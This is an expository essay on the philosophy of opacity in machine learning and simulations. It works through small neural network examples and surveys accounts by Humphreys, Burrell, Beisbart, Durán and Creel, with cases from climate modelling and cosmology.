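# Opacity in Machine Learning Models: Philosophical Accounts and the Limits of Explanation

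## What is known and what is unclear about a trained neural network

A computational system is opaque to a person or group when they lack relevant knowledge or understanding of it, and transparency is the opposite. Philosophers of science first used the term "opacity" for computer simulations, but it now appears mostly in discussions of machine learning, the family of methods in which a program adjusts a model to fit data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The standard example is the artificial neural network, which can be used to read handwriting, translate, hold conversations and predict how brain cells will respond to a picture. The makers of a network can print out every number inside it and may still be unable to explain, in terms another person could use, how it reaches an answer. Philosophers agree that something is missing in such cases but disagree about what it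 is.

### Units, weights and layers

A neural network consists of simple calculating units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by its own weight, adds up the products and a further number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. In the lecture notes *Multilayer Perceptrons*, Grosse writes this as a = φ(Σ wⱼxⱼ + b), where the x's are the incoming numbers, the w's the weights, b the bias and φ the fixed function. People usually include the biases when they speak of a network's weights.

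The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and the output layer holds the answer. Grosse explains that the layers in between are called hidden layers because nobody knows ahead of time what their units should compute, so this has to be learned in training.

A common choice for φ is max(z, 0), which leaves positive values of z unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear function such as this, many layers could compute no more than a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is also linear.

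The classic illustration is exclusive or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. In *Feedforward Neural Networks*, lecture slides based on the 2016 textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, Cinar and Gaussier (2020) show why a linear model cannot compute it. As x2 rises, the output has to rise if x1 is 0 and fall if x1 is 1, but a linear model multiplies x2 by the same coefficient in both cases. The linear model with the lowest average squared error outputs ½ for every input.

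### A network small enough to read

Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem:

h1 = max(x1 + x2, 0)

h2 = max(x1 + x2 − 1, 0)

y = h1 − 2·h2

There are only four possible inputs.

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

h1 counts how many inputs are 1, and h2 stays at zero unless both are. The output equals the count, except that a count of two is cancelled to give 0. Anyone who understands this can answer further questions about the network without redoing the arithmetic. For example, if h2 always gave 0, the network would output 2 for a pair of ones and still get the other three cases right.

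This network has nine weights, counting the biases and the zeros, and a person chose each one for a purpose. Other weights could compute the same function in a different way. In networks in actual use, the weights are not chosen one by one like this.

### Training, and what it leaves behind

Training starts from random weights and needs a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Cinar and Gaussier use the average squared error over the four cases. For each weight, gradient descent computes whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it.

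One step of gradient descent can easily be done by hand. Suppose every weight in the network above is right except w, the weight that multiplies h2. Its value is −1 and should be −2. In three of the four cases, h2 is 0, so w has no effect. In the fourth, the network outputs 2 + w, which is 1, and the correct answer is 0. The loss is therefore (2 + w)²/4, or 0.25, and its slope with respect to w is (2 + w)/2, or 0.5. Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, w moves to −1.05 and the loss drops to about 0.226. After many repetitions, w is very close to −2. In real training, all the weights change at once, and a procedure called backpropagation finds all the slopes in one pass forward through the layers and one pass back.

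Changing one entry in the data, so that the correct answer for two ones is 1, makes the target ordinary "or". The loss becomes (1 + w)²/4, which is lowest at w = −1. Since w already has that value, the same procedure leaves it unchanged.

The word "algorithm" tends to obscure the difference between the learning algorithm and the learned function. The learning algorithm is the written procedure that adjusts the weights in response to data, and it fits on a page. The learned function is the mapping from inputs to outputs that the network computes after training. The same learning algorithm produced "exclusive or" in one case and "or" in the other, so a person can know the algorithm perfectly and have no idea which function it produced. The layout of the network narrows the possibilities very little, since, as Grosse shows, one hidden layer with enough units can reproduce any table of binary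 inputs and outputs.

### Where reading breaks down

Trouble starts well before the networks get large. Poole and Mackworth's textbook chapter, also called *Feedforward Neural Networks*, takes a function only slightly harder than exclusive or: if x is true, return y; otherwise return z. With hand-picked weights two hidden units do the job legibly. One is on when x and y are both true, the other when x is false and z is true, and the output is close to 1 if either is on. Then the chapter trains a network of the same shape, with 10,000 passes through the eight possible cases, and obtains this:

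h1 = max(2.47x + 0.0000236y − 2.74z + 2.74, 0)

h2 = max(3.62x + 4.01y + 0.228z − 3.84, 0)

output = σ(−4.42·h1 + 6.64·h2 + 4.95)

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The trained network is accurate to within 1% in the worst case. Poole and Mackworth say that even in this simple example it is hard to explain why the network works, and that training it again can give quite different weights.

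With patience, one can still work out how the network produces its answers. The 4.95 makes 1 the default answer. The first hidden unit pushes the answer down to 0 in every case except x = 0, z = 1. The second pushes it back up to 1 when x and y are both 1. This account is correct, though it differs from the procedure a person would have designed. It also leaves the 0.228 unexplained, because that number has no identifiable function and all eight answers remain correct without it.

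The same chapter then describes a network that classifies handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs (one per pixel), 512 hidden units and 10 outputs (one per digit), with 407,050 weights and biases in total. It classifies 97.0% of the test images correctly. The network is tiny by current standards, as Cinar and Gaussier's slides already mention billions of parameters.

This network can't feasibly be read by listing every case, as the exclusive-or network can, because each pixel can take 256 values and the number of possible images has nearly 1,900 digits. One could instead group the cases by which hidden units are on. For any fixed pattern of units on and off, everything up to the last step, which turns ten totals into probabilities, is a linear formula. The exclusive-or network needs only three such patterns, but 512 units allow up to 2⁵¹², a number with 155 digits.

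Attempts to describe the hidden units one at a time have been partly successful. Each unit in the first hidden layer has one weight per pixel, so its weights can be displayed as a picture. Grosse shows a set of these pictures from a digit network, and many of them look like detectors for an edge at a particular place and angle. However, knowing that one unit responds to vertical edges in the upper right does not explain why the network classified an image as a 7, because the total for "7" is a weighted sum over hundreds of units, most of which also feed the totals for the other nine digits. If there is a second hidden layer, its units take their inputs from the first layer rather than from pixels, so their weights do not form a picture, and Grosse says that it is harder to visualise what they do.

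The digit network is opaque partly because it has so many weights, but also because a weight from the middle of the network means nothing by itself. Its contribution to an answer depends on the image and on the other weights. A telephone directory with 400,000 numbers is not opaque, because each line can be understood on its own.

### The puzzle as Gao and Ganguli put it

In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) ask whether neuroscientists would understand a neural circuit if they could record its wiring, its activity, and the way its connections change, all while the animal behaves. They point out that researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks. Researchers know all the connections, the dynamics of every unit, the rule that changed the weights, and every training example, and they can run virtually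 any experiment. "Yet a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us", Gao and Ganguli write, and so does a suitable benchmark for such understanding.

Gao and Ganguli take a candidate definition of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman. We understand a physical theory if we can say something about the solutions of its equations without solving them. Physicists, for example, can say a good deal about how a fluid will flow without computing the flow numerically each time. But if simulating the brain down to its ion channels were the only way to predict behaviour, Gao and Ganguli would be reluctant to say that anyone understood how the behaviour arises.

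The two networks above differ in this respect. Anyone can see in advance that a pair of ones will cancel in the exclusive-or network. A person could also calculate the digit network's output for any image by hand, in some 400,000 multiplications, but could not predict how a smudge in the corner would affect it without doing the calculation.

The puzzle is two experts' report on the state of their field in 2015, not a measurement. They qualify it by listing general results that do not require simulating a network in detail, such as how the complexity of the functions that networks can compute grows with depth. These results concern networks as a class and do not explain how a particular trained network arrives at its answers. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta was still quoting the passage as a fair description of the problem five years later. Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding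 in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, also points out that networks are not literally black boxes, because their builders know so much about what is inside.

### Three sources of opacity

People outside the laboratory often face a different obstacle. In *How the machine 'thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity.

Burrell distinguishes three forms of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state keeps its code, weights or data to itself. The second is a lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code or follow the mathematics even when the material is open to everyone. The third is a mismatch between how machine learning finds solutions, by optimising in very many dimensions, and how people reason, on a human scale and with the meanings they naturally attach to things. Burrell grants that one can build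 a learning system simple enough to follow almost completely, but she doubts that it would be of much use, because useful models have some unavoidable complexity.

Disclosure would remove the first obstacle, and education would remove the second. The third would remain even for an expert with full access and plenty of time.

In everyday cases, the three sources of opacity occur together. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) remarks that an end-user of Opus 4.8, a language model from the company Anthropic, still seems to face opacity in the philosopher Paul Humphreys's sense, which roughly means not knowing the relevant steps of a process. That is surely right, but the example does not isolate the third source, because Anthropic does not publish the model's weights and most users could do nothing with them if it did.

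The philosophical dispute concerns the third source. Chirimuuta explicitly sets lay users aside and asks what a maximally well-informed human being could comprehend. Burrell's paper does not settle the dispute. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, a post in a philosophy newsletter, calls the paper incredibly influential but criticizes it for never defining opacity, its core notion. The criticism has some force, because anyone who claims that a mismatch is an obstacle needs to say what it hinders.

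### Explaining the model, explaining the world

Explaining how a model gets from input to output does not guarantee an explanation of why the system it models, such as a cell or the climate, behaves as it does. Consider a staircase lamp with a switch at each end, wired so that the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. The exclusive-or network is fully transparent and predicts this lamp without error. Yet it gives no information about the wiring, which contains no counter and nothing that subtracts two.

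In science, the gap between understanding a model and understanding its object is easy to overlook because the two can look alike. Chirimuuta warns that in artificial networks that predict the activity of neurons in the brain, the units and connections do not represent biological neurons and their connections, even in simplified form. Scientists use these networks because they can approximate almost any mathematical relation between two sets of data. Someone could therefore understand such a network completely without understanding the brain tissue whose activity it predicts.

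The other distinction is between explanation and understanding. An explanation can be written down, while understanding is a state or ability of a person, and a person can have a correct explanation without understanding. For example, the full record of the arithmetic by which the digit network classified one image as a 7 is accurate and shows that the output had to be 7. Carl Hempel, who regarded understanding as subjective and peripheral to the philosophy of science, held that an explanation lets us understand an event in the sense that it shows the event was to be expected. The record comes close to meeting that standard but fails Feynman's, because someone who has it must still do the whole calculation again for the next image.

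## Humphreys's definition: not knowing the relevant steps of a computation

Philosophers of science also first wrote about opacity because of records like these, which are complete but too long for anyone to follow. Paul Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, in which a program traces how a system changes over time, often because nobody can solve the system's equations with pen and paper. In a 2004 book, he called the relation between the first and last states of many simulations "epistemically opaque" ("epistemic" means relating to knowledge), because "most steps in the process are not open to direct inspection and verification". In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) traces philosophers' preoccupation with the topic to Humphreys, and most later accounts are refinements or criticisms of his definition.

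### The definition of 2009

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) extends the idea from simulations to processes in general. A process is epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know, at t, every epistemically relevant element of the process. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

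Humphreys's definition applies to processes. He holds that code in a file becomes a simulation only when a machine runs it, so strictly speaking, only the run can be opaque, not the text of the program or a network's list of weights. Because the definition mentions an agent and a time, a run can be opaque to a student but not to her teacher, or to the student on Monday but not on Friday. The definition also sets a very high standard for transparency. Read literally, it makes a run as opaque to someone who knows a million relevant elements and misses one as to someone who knows none. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* defends the more natural idea that opacity comes in degrees.

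Humphreys relied on the stronger, essential kind of opacity to answer Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who had claimed that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. He replied that computational methods "push humans away from the centre of the epistemological enterprise". Before the 1940s, he says, theoretical science could not automate the path from a theory to its application so thoroughly that parts of the path became inaccessible to people. Now that machines do this routinely, people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a difficulty he calls the anthropocentric predicament. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, restates Humphreys's claim as a worry about scientists losing "epistemic control" and asks how far it is true.

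In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif takes "essentially" to mean that opacity is essential to the extent that an agent has no realistic way around the limits it actually faces. Human beings calculate slowly and have short lives, and these limits are enough to make opacity essential for them. Greif warns against reading the word as a claim about every possible world or about the process considered by itself.

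Essential opacity is also a property of a particular process, not of the question the process answers. Humphreys allows that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that now require simulation, the relation between the model and its application would no longer be opaque. The simulation would still be as hard to follow, but nobody would have to rely on it.

### Checking by hand

A person checking one operation a second without sleep would need about 12 days to check a million operations and about 32,000 years to check a trillion. In 70 years, they could check about 2.2 billion, so any longer computation is too long for one person to check.

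By this test, training the digit network of the previous section is essentially opaque to any human being, but its classification of a single image is not. Classifying one image takes about 400,000 multiplications, which a person doing one per second could finish in less than five days. If training went through 60,000 images ten times and needed twice as many multiplications per image, it would take nearly half a trillion multiplications, or more than 15,000 years at the same rate.

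Humphreys says that no group could in practice reproduce or understand the computations in most simulations. Whether a group could check them, however, depends on its size. Given a written record of a trillion operations, eight billion people could check it in about two minutes, because each line can be checked independently. Each person would then know 125 steps. Humphreys's definition does not specify whether humanity as a group would know all the steps, but it is hard to believe that anyone would understand the computation better afterward.

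Humphreys sometimes attributes opacity to speed, describing computations as too fast for people to follow. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, objects that speed is not the obstacle. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast to follow, yet a programmer can understand it immediately afterwards from the code and logs. Humphreys had suggested that a computation would become transparent if we imagined it slowed down until a human could examine each step. Creel answers that examining a long program this way might take longer than a human lifetime. The program's size and complexity make checking infeasible, and slowing it down would not reduce them.

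A definition by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, which Creel quotes, deals with this problem by adding a time limit. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The exclusive-or network easily meets this definition. The digit network would take five days without sleep, so it qualifies only if that counts as a reasonable time.

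Creel's second objection, which applies to Lipton as well as to Humphreys, is that following the steps from one input to one output does not make the whole model transparent. A huge program may have one very short path, such as the one from a faulty input to an error message, and it would be odd to call the program transparent because someone can trace that path. Requiring that a person be able to trace every path does not solve the problem, because a program may accept infinitely many inputs, and a person can't know they have covered all the paths unless they already know how the parts of the program fit together. Creel concludes that this knowledge is what matters, and bases one of her three forms of transparency on it.

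Even tracing every path through a network is not enough to explain why it works. The small trained network in Poole and Mackworth's textbook has only eight possible inputs, and anyone with a calculator can work through all of them in a few minutes, so it is simulatable in the strictest sense. But Poole and Mackworth still found it hard to explain why the network works.

### Which steps are relevant

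Humphreys requires knowledge only of the epistemically *relevant* elements, and he says little about which elements are relevant. He explains in a footnote that this depends on the kind of process. He also gives the example of a mathematical proof, in which one reader may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention.

Beisbart argues that the definition faces a dilemma because one can divide the same computation into steps in many ways. If the steps are large, they seem relevant, but there are few of them and a scientist can know them all. If the steps are as small as single additions, no one can know them all, but it is doubtful that each is relevant. Either way, the computation does not clearly count as opaque under the definition.

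The same dilemma arises with the digit network. In a coarse description, the network computes 512 hidden values from the pixels and then ten totals from those values. Anyone who has read this description knows both steps. A finer description has about 400,000 steps, none of which seems to matter much on its own. The network is surely opaque, so there is something wrong with counting its steps this way.

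Beisbart rejects the idea that the agent's own interests decide which elements are relevant, because it would make transparency too easy to achieve. A process would not be opaque to a person with no curiosity about it, since she would have no relevant elements left to learn.

In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed a way out of this dilemma. They treat a simulation as an argument that justifies a result from the model's assumptions and starting conditions. The relevant steps are the steps of this argument, and the simulation is opaque to an agent who cannot access and survey them all. The term "survey" comes from a debate about mathematics, in which Thomas Tymoczko called a proof surveyable if mathematicians can definitively check it by hand. He argued that Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem is not surveyable, because it relies on a computer to show that each of more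 than 1,000 configurations has a certain property. The proposal escapes the dilemma because nobody can check the whole of a long computation by hand, however they divide it into steps.

Beisbart accepts that this proposal is clearer than the original and probably close to what Humphreys meant, but he has two objections. The first is that it gives a new name to an old problem. Modellers have long known that they cannot check by hand whether a program solves its equations correctly, so they test it on problems whose solutions they already know, a practice called verification.

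The second complaint is more damaging, because it also applies to Humphreys. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows every relevant detail of the computations in a simulation and has checked that they are all correct. Susan knows that a variable exceeded 1 at some step, and she knows the values of all the variables one step earlier, but she may not grasp that those earlier values are the *reason* it exceeded 1. She also can't tell from these details alone what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong. To find out, she would have to calculate again or know the model well enough to anticipate the result.

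The process is not opaque to Susan on Humphreys's definition, or on Durán and Formanek's, yet she lacks the kind of grasp that Feynman asked for. Anyone who has just worked through all eight cases of Poole and Mackworth's small network is in her position, so the objection that Susan is impossible holds only for large simulations.

### Trust without transparency

Opacity raises the question of why anyone should believe a result when nobody can check the steps that produced it. Humphreys compares computations with scientific instruments. Philosophers have long disputed whether an instrument's user must know what happens between input and output to know that the display represents something real. In 2004, Humphreys concluded that where opacity is unavoidable, "we must abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency for computational science", and that scientists should improve their models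 by trial and error.

Durán has turned this attitude into a theory, computational reliabilism, which he first developed for simulations, partly in the 2018 paper with Formanek. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends it to machine learning. The theory borrows from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. In Durán's version, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if it comes from a reliable system, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. The evidence of reliability comes from what Durán calls reliability indicators, which include formal methods, measures of performance, the competence of experts and the standards of a research community.

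On this view, justifying a result requires only limited information about the computation, and most of its steps are irrelevant. Durán illustrates the contrast with BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data. Researchers used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. A believer in transparency would want to see how the system arrived at baricitinib, for example through a diagram linking the drug to proteins that help the virus enter cells, while a reliabilist would ask how people had built, tested and maintained the system.

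Durán's other example is a network that the computer scientists Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. They reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.954. Durán reads this as about 95% of faces classified correctly, but it is the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen "criminal" photograph above a randomly chosen "non-criminal" one. The score is high on either reading. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random and trained again, accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would achieve, which they took as evidence that the first result was not due to overfitting. Durán points out that accurate prediction does not establish scientific value, since Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well. He suggests that transparency might justify the belief that a given suspect is a criminal, whereas a reliabilist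 would judge the network unreliable.

Durán offers the case only to illustrate two kinds of justification, but it still seems unfair to transparency. On his definition, a person has a transparency-based justification once someone has shown her the path from input to output and she has reason to think it is the actual path. Few people who ask for transparency would settle for that. Looking inside the network can give someone a reason to reject its verdict, for example if she learns that the verdict was based on the curve of a suspect's mouth.

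Reliability is also difficult to establish. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models often achieve impressive accuracy under training conditions and then fail, sometimes spectacularly, in real-world use. A good record supports trust only where new cases resemble the old ones, and judging whether they do may require some knowledge of what the model responds to. A reliabilist may therefore have practical reasons to want the transparency that reliabilism doesn't require. This doesn't refute reliabilism, because Durán admits many indicators of reliability besides test scores.

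Koskinen (2023) raises a social objection. Scientists often depend on work they cannot check, and on a common view they manage this dependence through trust between responsible agents, under institutional control. An AI application is not a responsible agent, so scientists can only rely on it, not trust it, and Koskinen calls this reliance blind because the application is opaque. Durán can reply that reliability indicators include the expertise and customs of the people who build and maintain the system, so responsible agents are still involved. How much this reply helps depends on whether those people can answer for an output they could not have foreseen and cannot explain.

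Even if Durán is right that a good enough record justifies belief in an opaque network's outputs, the network remains as opaque as before. Reliabilism removes one worry about opacity, that opaque results are unjustified, but scientists still do not know *why* the network gives the answers it does. Susan's case suggests that even a complete justification would not explain this.

### Opaque to whom?

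People often call a system opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart proposes to read this as opaque to a human being, or to a scientist, of average ability. Greif distinguishes two ways in which opacity depends on the agent. Individuals differ in what they know about a model and what they want from it, and whole populations of agents are limited in how much information, and what kind, they can process. Individuals can change the first kind of opacity through training or new interests, but no amount of study will remove the second.

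Carlos Zednik builds his account on differences between individuals. As Sullivan (2022) summarizes his view in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, a stakeholder may ask a where, how, what or why question about a model, and whether the model is a black box depends on the question. A loan officer may want to know why the program turned down an applicant, while an engineer wants to know where in the network a fault lies. An answer that satisfies one may be useless to the other. This gives "relevant" a definite meaning, which Humphreys did not, but it implies that there are as many kinds of opacity as there are questions.

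Facchini and Termine, in *Towards a Taxonomy for the Opacity of AI Systems*, also take the meaning of opacity to depend on the user's purposes, background knowledge and abilities. They object that computer scientists often treat neural networks as inherently opaque and decision trees or linear models as inherently transparent. Their taxonomy has three main types of opacity.

Access opacity is the closest to Humphreys's definition. It occurs when people have limited access to the elements that matter for explaining, predicting and controlling a system. Having access to an element means knowing where it is and what role it plays. The causes of access opacity correspond to Burrell's three sources. Facchini and Termine add that one should say which component is opaque: the training data, the learning procedure or the resulting model. Someone may have full access to one of these and none to another.

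A model is link-opaque when it gives scientists too little information about the causes, mechanisms or laws behind the phenomenon they are studying. The remaining type, semantic opacity, appears to correspond to what Greif calls informational opacity when summarising the scheme. Informational opacity concerns the format in which a system stores and manipulates information.

Two of their examples show how broadly the word can be applied. A molecular biologist who wants to know how mutations lead to a disease may find a decision tree just as opaque as a deep network, because neither reveals the mechanism. But the biologist can follow every branch of the tree. She lacks knowledge of the cell, and calling the tree opaque for that reason blurs the difference between understanding a model and understanding what it models. In the other example, researchers who study human vision regard deep networks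 as more transparent than rule-based models because the networks work similarly to the brain, though Chirimuuta would dispute that similarity.

Greif thinks that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from leaving implicit whether opacity belongs to the system or to the observer. He holds that opacity is a condition of particular agents in relation to particular processes. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues instead that some instances of opacity in simulation and machine learning do not arise from the limitations of agents at all. The two positions are closer than they sound, because even if opacity is a relation, features of the system help determine to whom it is opaque. Similarly, whether a shelf is out of reach depends on both the person and the shelf's height. Greif's view becomes implausible only if "relative to an agent" comes to mean that the system's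 features do not matter.

A recent exchange shows why the agent must be chosen carefully. In June 2026 the philosopher Eric Schliesser, writing on Crooked Timber, used the term "Humphreys opacity" for an inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known useful output in time for the person who has to decide or take responsibility. A reader asked whether refrigerators, X-ray machines and mountain bikes are also opaque, since he did not know how they work. Schliesser answered that it depends on circumstances, because the notion is relative to the responsible agent. Another reader thought the first reader's ignorance was irrelevant and the test should be whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes when a thing fails. This second standard is more useful for machine learning because it excludes opacity that anyone could remove by asking an engineer.

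Schliesser's version also restores the time limit that Creel criticised. The limit makes sense here because a manager who must approve a decision today cannot spend months studying a finished run, as a physicist can. According to Schliesser, neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time, and it is not obvious that they could always do so afterwards. He agrees with a commenter that relying on a language model is in this respect like relying on a human expert, whose reasoning a client cannot survey either. Koskinen's objection suggests that the comparison fails in one respect, since one can hold an expert responsible but not a language model.

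### The missing higher-level descriptions

Humphreys wrote his definition for simulations, and how well it fits machine learning is a further question. Beisbart's *In Which Ways Is Machine Learning Opaque?* (2026) addresses that question. He first collects the problems that working scientists and commentators have in mind when they call machine learning opaque, such as trouble predicting accurately what a model will do. He then asks whether opacity in Humphreys's sense explains these problems. He concludes that it applies to some forms of machine learning and is one cause of the problems, but not the only one. Another cause is that researchers currently lack informative higher-level descriptions of their models.

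Beisbart's earlier paper helps to explain what such a description would do. Take a simulation of particles that attract one another. One can explain its final state by the physics of the computer's circuits or by the full sequence of computations, but both explanations are too long for a person to know. A person can know a third explanation, in terms of the model, which cites the particles' starting conditions, the law of attraction they obey, and the fact that the program solves the equations well enough. She may still struggle to see why those starting conditions lead to that result, which is why Beisbart counts simulations as opaque, but she can use the model to reason about it. The digit network also has circuits and computations, but it lacks a comparable third explanation because nobody has written down a law for identifying sevens that its multiplications implement.

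Humphreys knew that a complete list of small steps can leave out what one wants to know. He quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who remarked that a computer able to track every molecule in a glass of water would produce only "a mountain of computer tape", in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. However, Humphreys's definition covers only whether someone knows the elements, and leaves out the concepts needed to make sense of them.

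The number of steps in a computation does not determine how hard it is to understand. A program that adds up a trillion entries in a bank's books takes more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, but it is easy to understand because raising any entry by a pound raises the total by a pound. The digit network is opaque even though it takes far fewer steps.

A defender of Humphreys can answer that the bank's individual additions are not epistemically relevant, because anyone who knows that the program computes a sum knows all that matters. This is a good answer, but it supports Beisbart's point. The additions are irrelevant only because people have "sum" as a short, accurate description of what all the steps do together. Nobody has such a description of the digit network, so nobody can say which of its multiplications are safe to ignore.

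Beisbart sees two ways to use the word "opacity". It can be an umbrella term for all the difficulties people have in predicting, explaining and understanding these models, or it can name only the problem that does most to explain the others. The broader use is closer to how scientists talk and leaves room for several causes, but anyone who adopts it has to say each time what kind of knowledge is missing.

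## Creel's account: knowing the algorithm, the code and the particular run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that a person may lack about a computational system. *Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm the program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data used. She sets aside secrecy and lack of skill, and considers only what competent scientists or programmers with full access may fail to know.

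A program that sorts a list of names might repeatedly pick out the earliest remaining name, or it might split the list in half, sort each half and merge the two. These are different algorithms that produce the same list, and someone who knows which one the program uses has functional transparency. A programmer can write either algorithm in many languages and arrange the code in many ways, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing how the code carries it out. If a stray character in the data makes the list come out wrong on one run, the fault lies in that run, and someone who knows only the algorithm and the code won't find it.

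Creel's scheme owes something to the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that we should study an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, which representation and algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries out the algorithm. Creel says in a footnote that functional transparency resembles Marr's level of representation and algorithm, and that run transparency resembles his hardware level. The match is loose, because Marr's hardware level describes how a kind of machine works, while run transparency concerns a single run. Marr also has no separate level for code, since he was writing about vision and a brain has no program text.

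Creel's reasons for wanting transparency are largely practical. Detectors at the Large Hadron Collider register 600 million particle collisions a second, and software discards all but about 100 of them. When physicists considered using deep networks for the sorting, some called the change "a nightmare", because they wanted to check what the software was throwing away. Creel uses the term "artefact" for a result that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. Transparency helps people find artefacts when they have no other way to verify an output. She adds that, on some leading accounts, a scientific explanation must identify a mechanism's parts and their interactions, which nobody can do from inputs and outputs alone.

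### Patched climate models

Climate models grow as scientists add sub-models of the atmosphere, the oceans, ice and vegetation. The parts often fit badly, and programmers add *kludges*, local fixes that make the model work but have no basis in theory. Suppose a new ocean sub-model makes the simulated clouds too bright, and someone multiplies their brightness by 0.93 to compensate. The 0.93 doesn't describe any physical property of clouds. If another team later corrects the ocean sub-model, the factor will make the clouds too dim.

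Creel counts this as a failure of functional transparency. Even if the model's algorithm is tidy as described, the kludges can change which algorithm the program carries out.

She takes the case from Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), who are more pessimistic. In *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, they argue that complex simulation models face a form of confirmation holism, in which scientists can test a model as a whole but struggle to tell which parts are responsible for its successes or failures. They think this makes an analytic understanding of climate models extremely difficult or even impossible. Lenhard (2018), in *Holism or the Erosion of Modularity. A Methodological Challenge for Validation*, adds that kludging, tuning and using adjustable formulas are to some extent inevitable in building such models. If so, better programming habits will reduce the problem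 but won't remove it.

Recent practice gives some reason to doubt the stronger version of this claim. *Fixing High-ECS Models*, a 2022 conference abstract, discusses state-of-the-art models that failed to give an appropriate figure for the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, and asks whether scientists can still repair such models piece by piece. O'Loughlin (2023) points out that scientists do diagnose model errors despite the complexity, and suggests that they have a tacit working knowledge of how their models behave. This counts against "impossible", but it does not make the models functionally transparent, because a scientist can have a good sense of where an error is likely to be without being able to state the algorithm.

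### Two pipelines in cosmology

Errors can also go unnoticed in code whose algorithm is well known. Creel gives the example of a programmer who uses a Python integration function written by someone else. The function may accept a type of data that it handles differently than she expects, and it will return a number without warning. Tracing her own program line by line may not help, because the error comes from a mismatch between her expectations and the other person's code.

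Her main example comes from the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the history of the universe. Creel says that scientists implemented the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB, and that the comparison exposed integration errors cosmologists had not known about. Her source, *Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler and colleagues, 2017), describes something slightly different. It compares two analysis pipelines, CosmoSIS and CosmoLike, which implement the same equations independently. CosmoSIS calls CAMB for one intermediate quantity, the matter power spectrum, and CosmoLike calls CLASS. The first rounds of comparison "uncovered actual coding errors", but Krause and colleagues do not say these errors were in CAMB or CLASS. They mention integration accuracy separately, as one of the numerical details they had to check afterwards to bring the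 pipelines into closer agreement.

The corrected story still illustrates structural opacity. The scientists knew the equations but not how faithfully each pipeline implemented them. To find out, they compared intermediate results, such as distances and power spectra, and varied 27 parameters one at a time. If two pipelines agree on the distances but disagree on the power spectra, the discrepancy must arise between those two stages of the calculation. By the end, the pipelines' predictions differed by a Δχ² of 0.045, roughly the effect of moving one independent measurement by a fifth of its error bar.

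However, comparing the two pipelines would not have revealed a mistake in the fitted formula that both CAMB and CLASS use for how matter clumps on small scales, because the mistake would have affected both in the same way.

### Cosmic rays and flipped bits

Creel illustrates run opacity with telescopes that balloons carry high into the atmosphere to measure the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. Cosmic rays are intense at that height, and a particle that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which corrupts the data even if the algorithm and the code are correct.

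A single flipped bit can make the exclusive-or network give a wrong answer. Computers usually store the sign of a number in one bit. If that bit flips in the weight −2, the weight becomes +2, and the network outputs 4 for a pair of ones. The other three answers stay correct. Anyone who checks the original file of weights will find nothing wrong.

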